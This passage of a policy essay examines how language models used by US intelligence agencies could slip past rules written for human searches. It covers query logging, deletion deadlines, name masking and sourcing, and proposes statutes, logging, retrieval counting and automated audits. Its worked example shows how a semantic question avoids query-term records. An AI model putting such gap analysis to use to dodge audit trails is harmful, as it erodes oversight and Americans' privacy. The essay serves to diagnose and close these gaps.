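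The evidence for the first two premises is good. The tests of how cheaply models can identify anonymous writers support the first, and the seven years between the robbery in *Chatrie* and the Supreme Court's decision support the second. The third holds in some cases, notably purchased data. But when the law does not address a practice, that does not always mean legislators overlooked it. Congress has known for years that agencies buy location data, and the Senate has not taken up the bill that would stop them.

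Amodei's argument about weapons is different and in some ways stronger. A manufacturer knows more than its customers about where its product fails, and it is normal for an aircraft maker to set a maximum load. Anthropic can claim that kind of expertise about whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets, but it has no special expertise in how much privacy Americans should have.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because companies have not reliably kept their own rules. OpenAI removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations, refusing to drop only two. Each company can change its terms without a vote, and all three compete for the same government contracts.

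Suppliers can also set limits in odd places. As described earlier, Anthropic accepted the use of Claude on FISA material but not on bulk purchased data about Americans. The distinction has a basis, since a court supervises FISA collection and nobody outside the agency supervises purchases. But Anthropic drew that line in private talks, and the public learned about it only because the talks broke down.

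### Putting the limits into statute

Both arguments support letting Congress decide. If elected officials should make the decision, legislators have a better claim than a department's lawyers, and if the law is out of date, legislators can update it. Nguyen writes that the dispute did not settle who sets the limits on domestic surveillance, whether "the lab, the executive's own reading of 'lawful,' the courts, or Congress". He thinks Congress should, and he recommends that it add the main elements of NSPM-11 to the annual defense and intelligence bills. These elements include the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, the revised rules on autonomous weapons and money for independent testing. Horowitz also wants Congress to watch the security uses of AI closely as it writes this year's defense bill.

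Copying the memorandum's surveillance ban into law word for word would achieve little, because a statute against unlawful surveillance would also ban only what is already illegal. Legislators would have to name the uses they want to prohibit. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, tried to do so in March 2026 with a bill, the AI Guardrails Act. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance of people in the United States, from letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorization, and from using AI to launch nuclear weapons. The first two provisions closely resemble the limits that Anthropic refused to drop.

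Congress stated in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle that people must carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement remained in place when Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its framework, but it is a declaration of policy with no penalty attached.

A specific statute would also narrow the Pentagon's preferred clause, which permits "any lawful use". Once Congress prohibited a use, the clause would no longer permit it, without the supplier having to negotiate, monitor its customer or risk a designation. The prohibition would cover models from all eight companies on the classified networks and any model the government builds itself. Someone would still have to detect violations, and the supplier may have no way to see them on those networks.

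## Whether rules written for human searches hold when a model reads the data

Suppliers mostly can't see what analysts ask a model on a classified network, so Americans' privacy there depends on the agencies' own rules for handling intercepted messages. These rules include query rules for searches, retention limits that require agencies to delete old messages, masking that hides Americans' names in reports, and sourcing standards that make analysts document their claims. Officials wrote them for people who type names, open messages and write reports.

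Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal-policy institute, argued in Just Security in July 2026 that language models weaken all four rules. Each rule applies when a person takes a certain step, such as typing a name, and a model can reach the same information without that step. Patel thinks the danger is greatest under Executive Order 12333, which governs much American spying overseas without court supervision. The order lets agencies collect data in bulk, without choosing a target. The NSA once recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. To look for Americans in data collected under the order, the FBI needs only a "valid purpose" and must comply with the law in general.

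The agencies have started to adapt their rules. In *The Collection Fallacy*, Feldman (2026) calls guidance from November 2024 an important first step because it was the first to apply the order's rules, which officials had designed for databases, to AI models. *Interim Guidance on Foundation AI models issued by the Intelligence Community*, a summary of that guidance, says it covers how agencies acquire and modify models, as well as the models' prompts and outputs. Two months later, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive to all the intelligence agencies, acknowledged that using AI to analyze Americans' information "requires additional guidance".

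### One question about a protest, asked two ways

Suppose an American, Jane Roe, sent messages to a foreign target, and the NSA stored them under Section 702. Roe mentions buses, a permit and a meeting point, but never uses the word "protest". An analyst wants to know who is organizing a march in Washington.

If the analyst suspects Roe, the analyst would naturally search for Roe's name. NSA's *Querying Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024) treats the name as a "United States person query term". Before searching message content for it, the analyst must submit facts showing that the name is reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence. According to NSA's *U.S. Person Query Terms Explained*, compliance staff review every such term and the agency's lawyers give final approval.

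The analyst could instead ask a model, "Who is organizing the march?" The model reads the messages, links the buses to the permit and names Roe. The table assumes the NSA does not treat this question as a US-person query term.

| What the rules require | Search for "Jane Roe" | "Who is organizing the march?" |
|---|---|---|
| Search term | Roe's name | No record required |
| Date and analyst | Recorded | No record required |
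| Reason | A statement of facts | No record required |
| Approval | A named lawyer, for up to a year | None |
| Where Roe's name appears | In the log before the search | In the model's answer, if the agency saves it |
| Public statistics | One more query term | No change |

The NSA may log the question anyway, but its legal duty is narrower. The statute requires a procedure "whereby a record is kept of each United States person query term", as quoted in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review's *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certifications 2018*. ODNI reported in 2026 that the number of such terms the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center used to search message content had stayed relatively static. If analysts switched from searching names to asking questions, that number could stay level or fall while the agencies learned more about Americans.

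Searching by meaning instead of by specific terms does not make an improper search legal. Under the NSA procedures, every query must meet the same foreign-intelligence standard that binds the FBI, even if it names no American. A query about a purely domestic march would fail that standard either way, but an auditor would be less likely to notice a search by meaning.

The procedures may also cover more than Patel's argument suggests. They count a combination of details as a US-person query term if it is reasonably likely to identify a specific American, and "the organizer of Saturday's march" arguably fits. But a trained employee decides such cases, and an analyst in a hurry could conclude that the question doesn't identify anyone.

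Another gap is that labeling or organizing messages counts as "processing", not a query, as long as the software doesn't present information for a person to inspect or make affirmative use of it in an investigation. A model could therefore label every message about protests, and the query rules would arguably apply only when an analyst asked for the list. There is a reasonable case for this distinction, because a model that reads a thousand messages and shows an analyst three exposes fewer people's messages to a human than an analyst who reads them all. But the model would already have sorted people by their politics, and the sorting is useful only if someone later looks at the results.

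### Deadlines for deleting messages

Agencies generally have to delete messages after about five years if nobody has reviewed them, but they can keep those with intelligence value. A model can read every message and draft a reason to keep it. Patel expects officials who must sign huge numbers of these reasons to check them less carefully. Analysts may also mark more messages as useful, hoping a model will later find a connection in them.

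This is a prediction about language models, but simpler software has already caused a similar error. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) describes alerts in an FBI system that automatically marked stored items. The deletion software could treat any marked item as reviewed and keep it longer. One alert marked items as "empty" even though some contained information, for instance in e-mail headers. The FBI switched off that alert in October 2024 but could not tell how much it had kept too long, because its records did not distinguish automatic marks from human ones. The court thought the effect on privacy was probably small.

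A more damaging coding error in 2020 stopped the system from deleting some e-mails and chats, and the FBI wrongly kept about 72 million items collected under FISA. Staff opened 130,514 items after their deletion date, and the FBI passed on information from such items 193 times.

Agencies could avoid the problem of automatic marks by counting a message as reviewed only when a named person has read it. Models trained on intercepted messages are harder to deal with. ODNI acknowledges in its directive that some models may "reveal or recreate" classified data they have been exposed to, so deleting a message from a database might not remove it from a model. As Feldman points out, a model stores features of its training data as patterns, which an agency cannot look up and delete like files.

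### Hidden names and missing sources

Agencies usually replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1" in the reports they share. A reader who needs the name must ask the agency that wrote the report, which logs the request and its decision. Patel warns that a model could work out the name from several reports without leaving an obvious record. That guess, right or wrong, could affect which databases analysts search and whom the FBI investigates.

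The tests on anonymous interviews described earlier make this plausible, but their subjects had a substantial public presence and the texts were not intelligence reports. Human readers can also guess a name when a report gives someone's job and city, but a model can do it with less effort and for every report at once.

Models could also strengthen masking. The NSA procedures give the example of a script that replaces a known American's name with "U.S. Person 1". Such a script would miss nicknames and revealing descriptions, which a model could find. Before releasing a report, an agency could have a model try to identify the people in it and then remove the details that identified them.

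Sourcing standards protect accuracy more than privacy, although a false claim can put an innocent person under investigation. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, the standard for finished reports, is meant to let readers find and check the sources. Patel doubts that language models can meet it, because they generate answers from statistical patterns in their training data and may answer the same question differently each time.

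That objection is strongest when a model relies on what it learned in training. If the model searches a fixed set of messages and cites the ones it used, a reader can check them. Patel acknowledges this technique, known as retrieval-augmented generation, but notes that the government has not said whether it uses the technique. Some inferences will remain hard to check even with citations. In the invented example at the start, a model concluded from hundreds of messages that certain Americans were in debt. Even if it cited every message, few readers would have time to check them all.

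Official standards deal with part of this problem. ODNI's directive requires agencies to keep data traceable from a model's input to its output "to the maximum extent practicable". Agencies must also tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced a piece of data, with exceptions for security and operations. Federal News Network reports that a standard for open-source intelligence covers how officers should cite AI-generated reporting. Readers can learn from such a citation that a model was involved, but not whether its output was correct.

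### What the agencies have disclosed

Most public information about American agencies' models comes from speeches. On April 9, 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that Ellis expected "AI co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. The CIA tested 300 AI projects in a year, including some for translation and data processing, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. Ellis said people would still make the important decisions.

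These statements do not show how often models read Americans' messages. In *FISA*, a speech to the Senate, Senator Ron Wyden (2026) said he had asked several leading AI companies whether agencies could use their products to analyze bulk data on Americans. None denied it, which suggests that such use is possible but not that it has happened. Anthropic's agreement to let the NSA use Claude on FISA material is more specific, but it only permits the use and does not show that it has occurred.

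Even less is public in Britain. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, draws on leaks, procurement notices and speeches. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign-intelligence service, said their agencies used AI to summarize, generate ideas and find key information in large amounts of data. Privacy International infers that such tools can probably also analyze sentiment, map relationships and predict people's movements. It also cites a reported 2021 contract for Amazon to host the British agencies' data and £330 million in new money for a national-security technology fund, but neither shows what the agencies do with the investment. The group adds that Britain exempts its intelligence agencies from many rules, so outsiders have few documents they can use to check what the agencies do with AI.

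Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, predicts that a model could continuously scan Section 702 data for certain sentiments or attributes, but concedes that the exact search software is classified. Researchers outside government have shown that models can identify people from what they write, and court opinions describe failures in ordinary software. No public document shows an agency's language model bypassing one of these rules, so that part of Patel's argument remains a prediction.

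### Logging a model more closely than a person

An analyst who reads ten messages and remembers a name leaves, at most, a record of which files were open. If a model reads the messages, the agency's software could save the prompt, every search the model ran, every message it received and the answer. The log would then contain Roe's name and the question that produced it. The lack of a paper trail that Patel describes is therefore a record-keeping choice that agencies could change.

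ODNI's directive requires agencies to make AI systems auditable, audit them periodically and list each model in an internal registry. But the agencies do the auditing themselves, and no results appear to be public. The directive also based its risk rules on the 2024 framework that Trump has since rescinded.

Even a complete log would not fully show why a model gave its answer, because developers cannot yet reliably check how a model reasons. The log would also be a new store of private messages. Agencies already monitor their employees' computer activity for security, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court noted that the FBI's monitoring records probably contain some raw intercepted material. The FBI had not recently enforced the required training for people with access to those records. Logs of model activity would need their own access rules and deletion dates.

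### Counting retrievals instead of names

Another fix would treat any retrieval of information about an American as a query, whatever the analyst typed. The closest real test is the FISA Court's secret opinion of March 2026. CyberScoop reports that the court required agencies to count a search as a query if they use a filtering system to look for information about Americans. The court also required the agencies to "re-engineer" their filter tools, according to government talking points described by The American Prospect (2026). The administration planned to appeal, so the rule has not been clearly tested.

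The American Prospect reports that opinions with significant legal interpretations must become public within 180 days, which would have been mid-September. EPIC has sued for this opinion and was still seeking it near the end of Congress's final session of the year. Wyden says there is a separate secret interpretation of Section 702 that affects Americans' privacy, which the director of national intelligence refused to declassify.

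If the rule covered every retrieval by a model, it would also cover a lot of ordinary work. A model translating a foreign target's mail will constantly come across Americans, and requiring a lawyer's approval each time would make the tool nearly useless. Agencies could instead log every American named in an answer, and require approval only when an analyst asks for more about that person or searches for Americans who share a trait.

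The software would also have to identify who is American, which trained staff sometimes get wrong. In December 2024 the government told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that the FBI had made 2,275 US-person queries. It also reported 56 queries wrongly recorded as not concerning Americans and 261 wrongly recorded as concerning them. The FBI had deliberately mislabeled 113 of those 261 during system tests and updates.

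### Recorded purposes and automatic searches

Agencies could also give a model access to data only for a written purpose. FBI searches improved after staff had to write justifications in their own words, although new training began around the same time. ODNI's directive requires agencies to check that an AI system suits a particular use before accepting it for use or reuse. For the protest question, the analyst would first have to state a foreign-intelligence purpose, and the system would give the model only the messages relevant to that purpose.

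A recorded purpose is less useful when software chooses the searches. One NSA system searches Section 702 data using identifiers that the agency is already monitoring under Executive Order 12333. It ran these searches without confirming that they met the Section 702 standard, which defines foreign intelligence more narrowly. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court asked in 2024 whether the NSA could suspend them. The government answered that doing so would "significantly degrade" the agency's ability to produce complete reports. The government later concluded that internal policies kept the searches within the rules, but the court did not find that conclusion fully supported and ordered more information.

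An AI agent that writes its own searches would raise the same problem more often. The agency would have to check the purpose of each search, because a proper reason for the first may not justify later ones.

### Automated audits and published performance

Software could check every search before it runs or review the logs afterward. The NSA has tried the first approach, but its inspector general found that it had not finished building a system to prevent improper searches for Americans, according to the watchdog group POGO. Language models might be better than keyword filters at reviewing logs, because they could recognize the march question as a search for protesters. They would also raise false alarms, and a reviewing model might miss the same problems as the model it checks. An independent auditor should therefore also examine a random sample of the searches that the software did not flag.

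Patel wants Congress to require agencies to disclose how their models are trained, how well they perform and how they affect Americans. Agencies would also have to show that limits on retention, masking and queries still work. Federal law already calls for minimum documentation of AI systems that intelligence agencies buy, but internal paperwork doesn't inform the public. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, a pending bill, would require reports to Congress on sensitive queries. Those reports would leave out the march question unless the law also counted it as a query.

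Some kinds of performance are impossible to measure well. If a model flags someone as a threat and no attack follows, nobody can be sure whether the model was wrong or something else prevented the attack. Suppliers may also refuse to share training data, even with the government.

The privacy rules are easier to test. An inspector could plant messages from fictional Americans in a copy of the database and ask the model questions like the one about the march. The inspector would count how often the model named them, how often it recovered masked names and how many of those retrievals appeared in the log. An agency could publish the error rates without revealing a target or a source.
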